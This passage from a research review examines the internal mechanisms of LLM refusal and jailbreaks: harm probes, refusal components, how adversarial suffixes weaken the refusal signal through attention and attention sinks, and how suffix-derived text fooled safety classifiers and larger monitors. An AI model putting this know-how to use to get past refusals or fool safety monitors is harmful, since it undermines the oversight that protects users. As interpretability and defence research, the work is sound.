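All of these conclusions depend on the probes and directions detecting harm, and not something that merely accompanies it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models from 75 training runs and reads a harm direction at the last token of the request, the position that Zhao and colleagues identified. In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of that final token explained the readings. This is plausible because the activation at any position starts from the values that represent the token there. If the harmful requests in a dataset tend to end differently from the harmless ones, the resulting direction could therefore track those endings instead of harm.

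After the researchers corrected for the final token, the readings still agreed well between identically trained models, with a correlation of 0.74. The readings therefore reflected something consistent beyond the final token, but the agreement doesn't show that it was harm. The steering test by Zhao and colleagues is less vulnerable to the final-token problem, because steering along a direction that encoded only the final token would be unlikely to change a model's answer about whether a request is harmful.

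#### Harm or alarming words

A probe might also respond to alarming vocabulary. Ifebi and colleagues matched their harmful and harmless requests in length and sentence structure but changed the harmful phrase, so the vocabulary still differs. In one pair, a letter "inciting violence" becomes a letter "encouraging peace", and a probe could tell these apart by vocabulary alone. The matching therefore doesn't prevent surface features from distinguishing the requests, although Ifebi and colleagues argue that it does. The pairs in the role-play study have the same weakness.

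A better test would use alarming words in harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer program, and bland words in harmful ones. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models wrongly refused some harmless requests. If alarming words caused those refusals, the requests come close to the first half of this test. The activations at the end of these requests still grouped with those of other harmless requests, which suggests that the signal isn't just vocabulary.

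Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal weakened when requests were reworded, even though the attacker still wanted the same thing. The signal therefore probably reflects both meaning and wording, though a rewrite can also hide the intent well enough that a careful human reader would miss it.

#### Other datasets

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that simple probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with up to 99% accuracy before the model wrote anything, even when it went on to comply. A detector that combined several layers stayed above 94% under attack in tests on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

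The detector that Yin and colleagues built from harm-related activations was less consistent. They tested it on ten datasets using a score that is 1 for perfect classification and about 0.5 for random guessing. In Gemma-27B, it scored 0.985 on a set of plain harmful requests and 0.966 on one set of attacks, but only 0.437 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. A signal that separates benchmark requests well may therefore be of little use in ordinary conversations. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, so a direction fitted to one mix of requests could miss other kinds of harm.

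#### Whether a readable signal is recognition

A harm signal that a probe can read counts as recognition only if the model uses it, and the probes for translated requests can't show whether it does. Ifebi and colleagues fitted a new probe to each language, so each probe could find information wherever it was, even if the model's later layers don't use it.

The best evidence that a model uses its harm signal is still the steering test by Zhao and colleagues, in which changing the signal changed both the model's refusals and its answers about harm. That test used plain requests such as making a cake. Probes show that a similar signal is present when a model complies after a prefilled opening or in role-play, but not that the signal still has the same effects. Researchers could check this by asking a model, within a successful role-play prompt, whether the request is harmful. If the model answered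 yes, and erasing the harm signal changed the answer to no, this would be good evidence that it had recognised the harm and complied anyway.

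## Searching for the components that produce refusal

A model that recognises harm still has to turn that information into a refusal. Researchers have tried to find the attention heads, MLPs and neurons (the thousands of small units inside each MLP) that do this. If only a few components matter, that would help explain how a small change to the prompt can unlock a whole harmful answer, because the change would only have to disturb those few. Recent studies give different numbers of components, but they count different things.

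### How researchers score a component

One score measures how much a component contributes to the refusal direction, which researchers call "writing". Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the average difference in the stream between harmful and harmless requests is the sum of the components' average differences. If $r$ is the refusal direction at some layer and $r_c$ is the difference in component $c$'s output, the score is $(r_c \cdot r)/\lVert r \rVert^2$. Chowdhury and colleagues used the same calculation for role-play framings. A head that scores 0.25 supplies a quarter of the direction, and a component that pushes against refusal has a negative score. The scores of all the components before that layer add up to one.

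Another score uses words. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, convert the residual stream $h$ into a score $z$ for each possible next token, as if the model stopped computing there. They then compare a set $R$ of refusal words with a set $C$ of compliant words:

$$S(h) = \log \sum_{w \in R} e^{z_w(h)} - \log \sum_{w \in C} e^{z_w(h)}$$

A component's score is the change in $S$ when it adds its output to the stream.

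Neither score shows that refusal depends on the component, because later layers may cancel what it writes. A component can also matter without writing towards refusal. For example, a head may copy information about harm to a position where a later MLP uses it. Researchers therefore also ablate or patch components and check whether the model still refuses. Testing groups of components is more informative, because backup components can hide the effect of ablating one, but there are too many possible groups to test them all.

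### Evidence for a small set

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, searched four models of 2 to 24 billion parameters for a small group of components that produce refusal. They treated each MLP as one component and all the attention heads in a layer as another. They first removed the refusal direction from the output of every component before a chosen layer near the middle of the model, which stopped most refusals. They then dropped components from the intervention one at a time, each time choosing the one that seemed to matter least, until dropping another would have noticeably weakened the effect.

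| Model | Blocks left | Share of components before the chosen layer | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 48% | 88% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 | 38% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 | 29% | 101% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 28% | 91% |

The last column compares the rate of harmful answers with the rate after removing the direction directly from the residual stream at the chosen layer.

Siu and colleagues call these sets "sufficient", meaning sufficient for stopping refusal. The result shows that the other blocks can't keep the model refusing on their own, but not that the selected blocks could produce a refusal by themselves. A reverse test provides closer evidence for that. When the researchers removed the direction only from the other blocks, attack success was 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi, so the selected blocks could sustain refusal without those contributions. Attack success was 17.8%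 in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, so the other blocks still had some influence in those two models.

The sets are also not unique. At the start of the final pruning stage, dropping any single block made almost no difference. More than half of the later choices were close to ties, and breaking them at random gave somewhat different sets that worked about equally well. Depending on the model, 8 to 12 blocks appeared in every set.

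Other studies find small groups of neurons or attention heads that affect refusal. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, report that about 50 of the roughly 350,000 neurons in Qwen3-4B control much of its standard refusal wording. They also cite earlier work on Llama-2 in which switching off one attention head raised attack success from 4% to 64%. This is hard to reconcile with Arditi's report that Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused strongly without the heads that had seemed most responsible. The researchers may have chosen different heads or switched them off differently. In reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small fraction of heads associated with less refusal, which it calls "Refusal Suppression Heads".

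### Evidence for many contributors

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how specifically each head in OLMo-3-7B writes along the refusal direction just before the reply. The top head accounted for about 12% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of everything written along the direction at that position. None of the top ten heads simply copied a harm signal, and one wrote against refusal.

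These percentages measure what the heads write, not the effect of removing them. Switching off the top ten heads might stop almost every refusal or hardly any.

The labels "sparse" and "distributed" are also misleading here, because the "distributed" result involves fewer attention heads than the "sparse" one. The "distributed" result involves 67 heads, and models of this size often have about a thousand. The "sparse" set, which Siu and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, contains four whole attention blocks with 32 heads each, or 128 heads, plus seven complete MLPs.

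The two results are also compatible because many components can contribute to refusal while a smaller group determines whether the model refuses. The blocks that Siu and colleagues selected supply only 50% to 63% of the refusal direction, and the blocks they dropped supply the rest. If a model refuses when the signal is above 6, and the signal normally reaches 10, then removing a group of components that supplies 5 would stop refusal, even though many other components supply the other 5. This is only a possible explanation, because Siu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson studied different models and neither ran the other's test.

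Redundancy makes any such group hard to identify. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports redundant features for refusal, and Kwon failed to find a compact circuit for the effect of prefilled openings. In Reblitz-Richardson's ablations, removing the refusal direction throughout OLMo-3 reduced refusals from 25% to zero on one set of requests, but removing it after a single layer raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100 on a different set. In the second test, the model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, while removing random directions changed none of its decisions. Later layers may write the direction again after its removal, which could explain why the model still refused but not why it refused more often.

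### Attention or MLPs

Siu and colleagues found that the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction come from attention blocks, which tended to write towards refusal on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Most MLPs wrote towards refusal on both, so their output did less to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Weng and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They used their score for refusal words to compare 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. In every chat model, MLPs contributed more than attention to favouring refusal on harmful requests over harmless ones.

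Most of this disagreement comes from where the researchers looked. Siu and colleagues searched only the blocks before a layer near the middle of the model. Weng and colleagues measured support for particular words, which models tend to select in later layers. In their chat models, the last quarter of the layers typically supplied 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution to refusal, and Siu and colleagues' search stopped too early to find those MLPs. Attention may build up the refusal signal by the middle of the model, and later MLPs may then turn it into words.

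Weng and colleagues tested this sequence by patching. They paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones and copied attention outputs from the harmful run into the harmless run at several layers. In another condition, they also held selected later MLPs at their original outputs. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused with reasoning switched off.

| Model | No change | Attention patched | Attention patched, MLPs held |
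|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, patching attention caused extra refusals, and most of these refusals disappeared when the later MLPs could not respond to the patch. This is good evidence that attention passes information about harm to the MLPs, which then help produce the refusal. This may not be true of every model, since patching attention had almost no effect on refusals in Qwen3.5-9B and little effect in any of the three models tested with reasoning switched on.

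On new prompts, holding the selected later MLPs in place removed 27% to 83% of the change in the refusal-word score, depending on the model. As a control, holding attention in place at the same layers removed only 19% in Gemma and made the change larger in Llama and Qwen, so MLPs matter more than attention at those layers. But in a second control, holding randomly chosen later MLPs in place also removed 30% to 84% of the change. In Gemma, the random MLPs worked almost as well as the selected ones, so many of its later MLPs seem able to pass the signal on.

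Safety training seems to strengthen this last step. In all 18 models, the MLPs contributed more to refusal in the chat version, but harm was no easier to read from the activations than before training. Liu and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after training and found that all the changes above their threshold were in attention, with none in the 50 neurons they had linked to refusal. These findings are compatible if training mainly changes what attention passes to the existing MLPs. However, the comparison ignored small changes, which could add up.

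### Wording or decision

A component might control whether a model helps with a harmful request, or only how it phrases its refusal. The neurons that Liu and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B mostly affect the phrasing. Switching them off changed the form of the reply for 80% of 520 harmful requests. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its usual refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. It gave harmful help only three times, each time with a disclaimer. A researcher who counted standard refusal phrases would have wrongly concluded that most refusals had disappeared.

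Another test in the same work seems to contradict this. On a small set of requests, switching off the neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. The replies in that test were only 60 tokens long, so Liu and colleagues may have counted some as compliant before a warning appeared. They do not explain the difference.

*Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, Palo Alto Networks' post about the research, places refusal in "a thin template layer" and recommends the company's own filtering products. The paper supports a narrower claim. The model still gave warnings even when the researchers switched off 500 neurons, so something besides the template was keeping it from helping.

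The first words of a reply influence the rest, so the wording of a refusal is not completely separate from the decision to refuse. When Liu and colleagues copied the neurons' activity from a harmful prompt into six harmless ones, the model refused all six. Producing the usual refusal opening may therefore be enough to cause a refusal, but removing it does not by itself cause a harmful answer. In this model, a jailbreak that only suppressed the opening "I can't" would more likely produce a warning than full instructions.

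The same distinction affects the other studies:

| Study | Models | Components | Measure of refusal | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Four, from four families | Attention and MLP blocks before a middle layer | Whether a classifier judges the reply harmful | Removing the refusal direction from groups of blocks |
| Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo-3-7B | Attention heads, plus the MLPs' total share | Writing along the refusal direction | None on individual heads |
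| Weng and colleagues | 18 pairs, from three families | Attention and MLP blocks at every layer | Score for refusal words, plus some full replies | Patching attention and holding MLPs |
| Liu and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-4B | Neurons | Score for refusal words, plus full replies | Switching neurons off and patching them |

Siu and colleagues have the best evidence about the decision to refuse, because they judged whether the model gave a harmful answer. Weng and colleagues checked some of their results with different word lists. This protects against an unlucky choice of word list, but a score based on words still can't distinguish that decision from a habit of phrasing.

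### How much is specific to harm

Models also refuse harmless requests that they can't answer, such as a question about an invented person. If those refusals use the same components as refusals of harmful requests, many of the components aren't specific to harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has one prompt about something fictional or unsupported, one asking for something real but sensitive, and a version of each that the model should answer. The tests covered Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, both as released and after further training on the two kinds of refusal.

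For each kind, they computed a direction from the average difference between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. The two directions were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the model, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. If $s$ is that similarity, the fraction of each direction's squared length that lies along their common direction is:

$$\frac{1+s}{2}$$

By this measure, 85% to 90% is shared across kinds of refusal and 10% to 15% is specific to each kind. This is only a rough measure of how much they rely on the same components, because different components can write along the same direction.

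Shared wording probably explains part of the overlap between the directions. At the last layer, their common direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret". But the directions were most alike at much earlier layers, before models usually select their words, so wording is unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

A probe trained on safety refusals also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals got only 58% to 63% of the safety cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared part. Another possible explanation is that the knowledge probe learned to detect invented names, which the safety prompts don't contain.

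The signals specific to each kind diverged sharply in the last few layers. Switching off the ten heads that contributed most to the knowledge-specific signal weakened it much more than switching off random heads. So at least some components seem to be specialised, which fits Joad and colleagues' finding that many other refusals remain after a safety direction is removed. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies why. Their account of the first step seems too simple, because a model needs some information about what is wrong with a request before it can commit to refusing.

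What triggers a safety refusal may also differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see how refusals and moral judgements changed. In OLMo-3, swapping a broad set of moral information reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal, about as much as swapping a single harm direction did. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping broad moral information reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal. The OLMo result comes from only 42 pairs of requests, and a direct test of the gap between refusal and judgement was inconclusive.

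### Layers, positions and model families

The steps leading to refusal occur in a fairly consistent order across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Attention makes harm easier to read from the activations in the early layers, a usable refusal direction is present by about the middle layers, and later MLPs do the most to make refusal words likely. The exact timing varies. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing harmful content in the activations with harmless content reduced refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14, but not at layer 16. The same replacement still reduced refusal at layer 16 in OLMo-3, so refusal seems to be settled earlier in Llama.

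*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) is a partial exception, because its most influential refusal heads are concentrated in the lower layers. The study searched for heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section before the answer. These heads may supply information to the refusal mechanism, while the other studies mostly found components that write the refusal itself.

Most of this evidence comes from the last position before the answer, but refusal signals also appear at other token positions. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, the MLPs added little support for refusal words during the reasoning and much more just before the answer. Reblitz-Richardson also found that activations at the last position vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models from different families, far fewer than at the request's tokens. The difference may have little to do with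 refusal, because the last position always holds the same marker.

Individual components differ much more between model families. Switching off the 50 highest-ranked neurons reduced the refusal-word score by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 4B, and not at all in Gemma 2 9B or a Gemma 4 model. Yet holding a few whole MLPs fixed removed more than 80% of the patching effect in Gemma 4 12B, so MLPs matter for refusal in that model even if no group of 50 neurons does. Liu and colleagues warn that their standard ranking works poorly on architectures like Gemma's, so they may have switched off the wrong neurons.

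## Comparing the same request with and without an adversarial suffix

An adversarial suffix changes whether a model refuses a request without altering the request itself. Researchers can therefore study the suffix's effect by running the model on the same harmful request with different text after it each time, then comparing the activations.

A working suffix unlocks the harmful answer, but it also makes the prompt longer and stranger, so comparing it with the bare request mixes two changes. Random text of the same length controls for the added length and strangeness. A failed suffix from the same automated search is an even better control, because it looks just like a working one.

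The comparison is unusually clean in chat models because the activations at the request's own tokens are the same with or without the suffix. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) bases a jailbreak detector on this fact. The same fact means that a probe for harm at those tokens gives the same result whatever suffix follows, so a harm signal there is not evidence of what the suffix does.

### The refusal signal and the heads that write it

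Arditi and colleagues made this comparison in Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They took one suffix that worked on the model and 128 harmful requests that it normally refused. They ran the model on each request alone, with the suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. As a baseline, they also ran it on 128 harmless requests.

The researchers measured how closely the activation at the last position before the reply aligned with the refusal direction. The similarity was high for plain harmful requests and stayed high when they added random text. When they added the adversarial suffix instead, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

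They then examined the eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction, all in layers 10 to 14. These heads normally attend mostly to the request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended mostly to the suffix and wrote much less along the refusal direction. Random text did not have this effect.

This suggests that the heads pick up harmful content from the request, and that the suffix draws their attention elsewhere, so the refusal signal never builds up. But Arditi and colleagues only observed these changes. They did not force the heads to attend to the request again to see whether refusal came back, and they say that one suffix on one model is not a full explanation.

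They also note that their result conflicts with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, which found that suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if harm and refusal are separate signals, as Zhao and colleagues later argued.

### How a suffix takes attention from the request

Because an attention head's weights sum to one, any attention that goes to the suffix has to come from somewhere else. If $u_i$ is token $i$'s relevance score, converted into a positive number, the request's share of the attention is:

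$$A = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{request}} u_i}{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{whole prompt}} u_j}$$

Suppose the request's tokens total 10 and the rest of the prompt totals 2. The request then gets 10/12 of the attention, or 83%. A random suffix that adds 3 lowers this to 10/15, or 67%, and an adversarial suffix that adds 28 lowers it to 10/40, or 25%. The request's own numbers stay the same here, but in a real model the suffix can change them too, because it affects the activation at the position doing the attending, and the scores depend partly on that activation.

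The invented numbers match a drop that Hu, Chen and Ho measured in Gemma-2-9B in *Attention Slipping* (2025). For every head in every layer, they divided the request's share of attention with a suffix by its share without one. The median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search for a suffix to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so its length can't explain the drop. The ratio also fell in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

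Hu and colleagues say that this loss of attention ultimately causes the jailbreak, but their measurements show only that the two occur together. The median covers all the heads, most of which may have nothing to do with refusal. Jailbreaks did succeed less often when they sharpened attention, which makes each head concentrate on fewer tokens. But they say sharpening could work either by returning attention to the request or by concentrating it on the added text until the model loses track of what the user wanted. Only the first would support their explanation.

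*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) has better causal evidence. Its experiments altered the flow of information from the suffix to the markers just before the reply, where much of the refusal signal normally forms. Blocking that flow stopped the jailbreak, and transplanting it restored the jailbreak.

The paper also measures how strongly the suffix dominates the information attention carries to those markers. Adversarial suffixes dominated about 1.5 times as much as other suffixes. Those that dominated more also tended to work on more requests, but the correlation was moderate (0.55), so two suffixes that dominate equally can still differ a good deal in how many requests they unlock.

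#### Losing the request or gaining the suffix

"Hijacking attention" can mean two different things. If $a_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is what the head copies from it, the head's output is:

$$o = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{request}} a_i v_i \;+\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{suffix}} a_j v_j \;+\; \text{the rest}$$

A suffix could weaken refusal by shrinking the first sum, in which case it works as a distraction and its content hardly matters. It could also work through the second sum by adding something that pushes against refusal.

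An adversarial suffix could weaken a head's response to a harmful request by drawing attention away from the request, or by adding content that counteracts the response. Blocking attention to the suffix doesn't separate these explanations, because it removes what the heads copy from the suffix and normally also returns the lost attention to the request. Some evidence favours the second explanation. When Yin and colleagues split the response of individual heads into parts, the words that the attacks added actively lowered the response of the weakened heads. A cleaner test would keep the attention weights from the jailbroken run but replace what the heads copy from the suffix with what they copy from random text. If the model still complied, drawing attention away from the request would be enough to explain the jailbreak.

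### Which suffixes work on other requests

One suffix shows little about suffixes in general. Ball and colleagues tested many more in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025 and was published in a journal in June 2026. For each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes for every one of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

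Some suffixes worked on many requests and others on few. The number of suffixes that worked also varied widely between requests. A suffix sometimes failed on the request it was made for but worked on others.

The researchers looked for properties that go with success. The first is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. If $h_{\text{plain}}$ is the activation for the request and $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, this is $h_{\text{plain}} \cdot \hat r$. The second is how far the suffix pushes the activation back along that direction:

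$$\text{push} = h_{\text{plain}} \cdot \hat r \;-\; h_{\text{suffix}} \cdot \hat r$$

The third is the sideways shift, which is the size of the change that remains after removing the part along the refusal direction. For example, if refusal lies along the first axis and a suffix moves a request's activation from (8, 1) to (3, 5), the refusal activation without the suffix is 8, the push is 5, and the sideways shift is 4.

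Ball and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts success from all three properties together. The table shows how much each one matters. A positive number means more of the property goes with more success, and the numbers are comparable because the researchers put all three properties on the same scale.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal activation of the plain request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
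| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation in success accounted for | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The push matters most in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own refusal activation matters more. For a combination with a 10% chance of success and average values for the other properties, increasing the push by one standard deviation would raise the chance to about 24% in Llama-3.2-1B and about 80% in Llama-2-7B.

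Once the statistical model includes the push against refusal, the sideways shift has no consistent relationship with the suffix's success. On its own, the shift was correlated with success in all four language models, probably because suffixes that push hard against refusal also tend to change other things.

Ball and colleagues found that refusal activation alone predicted a suffix's success only in Vicuna. In Qwen and Llama-2, it became important when they also accounted for how far the suffix pushed the activation away from refusal. One explanation is that a request with a stronger refusal signal needs a larger push to reach the same level. If two requests start at 10 and 6 and a suffix brings both down to 3, the pushes are 7 and 3, but the remaining signal is the same. The outcome may simply depend on how much signal remains, which would fit the idea that a model refuses when the signal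 is above some threshold.

In every model, the similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the suffix's success. So a suffix's success mostly doesn't depend on the topic it was made for, which is roughly what we would expect if there were a single refusal direction.

The link between the push and success is still a correlation, and its strength varies. In Llama-3.2-1B, the push leaves four fifths of the variation in success unexplained. Suffixes made for Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen more often than suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama. The Qwen-to-Llama transfers succeeded too rarely for the analysis to find any significant effect.

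In all four models, the three most successful suffixes strongly reduced the activation's alignment with the refusal direction, while the three least successful reduced it only slightly. All of these suffixes came from the same kind of search, so looking like gibberish can't by itself explain the difference.

### Weaker refusal or a stronger pull to continue

All of this work measures what happens to refusal, but a jailbreak could also succeed by strengthening whatever competes with refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies that competition in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B.

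They also made only a small change, moving an agreeable phrase from inside the user's turn to just after it without changing the prompt's wording. In the new position, the phrase acts much like a prefilled opening to the model's reply. The models usually refused the first version and complied far more often with the second. The researchers patched one attention head at a time between the two runs, and only a few heads had much effect. In Llama-2, these were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27.

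They then switched off each influential head during the jailbreak, and called it a safety head if harmful answers became more common or a continuation head if they became less common. Strengthening the heads had the opposite effects. In Llama-2, making three safety heads five times as strong cut harmful answers from 16.0% to 4.4% on one set of requests and from 58% to 16% on another.

The safety heads seem to have different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues adapted a task from Zhao and colleagues in which the model must answer whether a request is harmful. Switching off safety heads in Llama-2 lowered the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so those heads probably help it recognise harm. In Qwen, switching them off changed nothing, but making them five times as strong lowered the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. The researchers conclude that Qwen's safety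 heads control refusal, because strengthening them made the model give the negative answer even when the positive one was correct.

Switching off the "continuation heads" makes harmful answers less common, but that alone doesn't justify the name, because switching off any head the model needs for writing a coherent answer would do the same. Strengthening these heads makes harmful answers more common, which weakens this objection but doesn't prove that their function is to continue text. The replies were also only 32 tokens long, which is enough to see how an answer starts but not whether the model finishes it.

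It is too early to extend this result to adversarial suffixes, which Deng and colleagues list among the attacks they have not tested. A researcher could test it by adding working and failing suffixes to the same requests and checking whether the working ones raise the activity of continuation heads as well as lowering the refusal signal. If they do, measuring the refusal signal alone would miss part of the cause, and this might account for some of the variation that Ball and colleagues could not explain in Llama-3.2-1B.

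### Why these tokens

The attention results show that a suffix works partly because heads attend to it, but they don't explain what about its tokens makes the heads do so.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their meaning seems to justify. Other common sinks are the first token of a prompt, punctuation and chat markers. Each sink changes later activations along the refusal direction, and over many layers these changes add up and suppress the refusal signal. Weakening the sinks' influence cut attack success by up to 84%, so they are partly responsible for that success, at least in the most favourable case.

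This connects suffixes to something transformers also do with ordinary text, which is more informative than saying that the suffix "hijacks" attention. It also bears on whether suffixes work because the model attends less to the request or because it attends more to the suffix. If the sinks push activations away from refusal, suffixes do more than distract the model. But being a sink can't be enough by itself, because punctuation and chat markers can also be sinks, and models regularly refuse harmful requests that contain them.

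A 2026 workshop paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, studies four safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe and don't write replies. In all four, patching traced the effect of a suffix first to MLPs in the early layers, at the suffix's own tokens, and then to attention, which carried the effect to the rest of the text.

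Suffixes from separate searches also repeatedly activated the same small set of MLP neurons, and the researchers identified the kinds of text those neurons respond to. They then used this to write readable text that misled both the classifiers and monitors about ten times larger. This is the closest anyone has come to explaining why the suffixes contain the tokens they do, because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to design new inputs, and those inputs worked as predicted. On this account, the tokens look meaningless to a person, but each one activates a neuron that the classifier has learned to associate with safe text.

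It is uncertain whether chat models work this way. The classifiers belong to the BERT family, in which every token can attend to later tokens. A suffix can therefore change how the classifier represents the request, which is impossible in a chat model. A chat model also has to produce an answer rather than just a label. The first step could still be similar, since early MLPs in chat models process the suffix's tokens before later heads attend to them. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* leaves the role of MLPs in chat models open.

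There may be no deep reason why a suffix contains the particular tokens it does. The search keeps whatever tokens make the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing, whether or not they mean anything. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each model, and the successful ones had similar effects on the refusal signal. A good explanation would therefore identify a property that many different strings share, without having to explain each token.

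For chat models, the properties researchers have found so far all measure the model's internal response to the suffix, such as how strongly the suffix pushes against refusal or what share of attention it receives. Once the model has read the suffix, these measurements can help predict whether it will comply, even before it writes a word. Researchers still have to run the model on an unfamiliar suffix to find out whether it works.

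## Tracing single jailbreak attempts step by step

Statistics over thousands of suffixes show what successful attacks tend to have in common, but not how a particular prompt produces its reply. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, to trace a single jailbreak through Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the prompt to the point where the model went back to refusing. They built graphs for several words of the reply, so their work bears on both the tipping and continuation questions.

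### How researchers build and test a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which starts by training a substitute for the model's MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLPs write to the residual stream, using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

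In an 18-layer test model, the best version of the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. To study a given prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections, the error nodes, for whatever the substitute gets wrong. They also copy the attention weights from the original run and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original output, but only because the researchers built it to, so the match doesn't show that both reach the output in the same way.

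With attention fixed, features influence each other by simple addition. If $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$, the total input to $t$ is:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a "harmful request" feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 2.5. It receives +2 from a feature for weapons, +1.2 from one for requests for instructions, −0.6 from one for school lessons and +0.4 from an error node. The total is 3, so the feature becomes active, and each contribution appears as an arrow in the graph. Without the weapons feature, the total would be 1 and the feature would stay inactive.

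Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the ones that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which together explain 20% less of the behaviour than the full set. The researchers then group similar features by hand and give each group a label, such as "making the weapon".

The finished graph is a hypothesis about how the original model works, and the researchers test it by changing features in that model. For example, Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

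These tests are coarser than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once, trying several layers and using the one with the largest effect. Their graphs predict the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on the substitute being accurate.

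### The route from a plain request to a refusal

As a baseline, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku directly how to make a certain weapon. The model refused, and they traced the first word of the refusal, "I". The weapon's name activated features for that weapon. Those features and the word "make" activated features for making the weapon, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. The request features and features for a user-assistant conversation then activated more general features for harmful requests and refusals, which made "I" more likely.

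The researchers also found that, across prompts, features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed into general "harmful request" features. The specific features are mostly active on ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones are mostly active when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns many categories of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to the general features, which trigger a refusal.

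They also note that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contain few refusal features. This is weak support for their idea, because such dictionaries can miss features that the model has. Comparing the connections in one model before and after fine-tuning would be a better test. Still, the idea fits Weng and colleagues' finding that safety training increased the MLPs' contribution to refusal without making harm easier to read.

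Across 200 varied harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features' outputs fall loosely into several groups, which the researchers take as a sign that the general part of this system is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

If the general features depend on the specific ones, a prompt could avoid a refusal by keeping the right specific feature inactive. The jailbreak seems to have worked this way.

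### A word puzzle that partly worked

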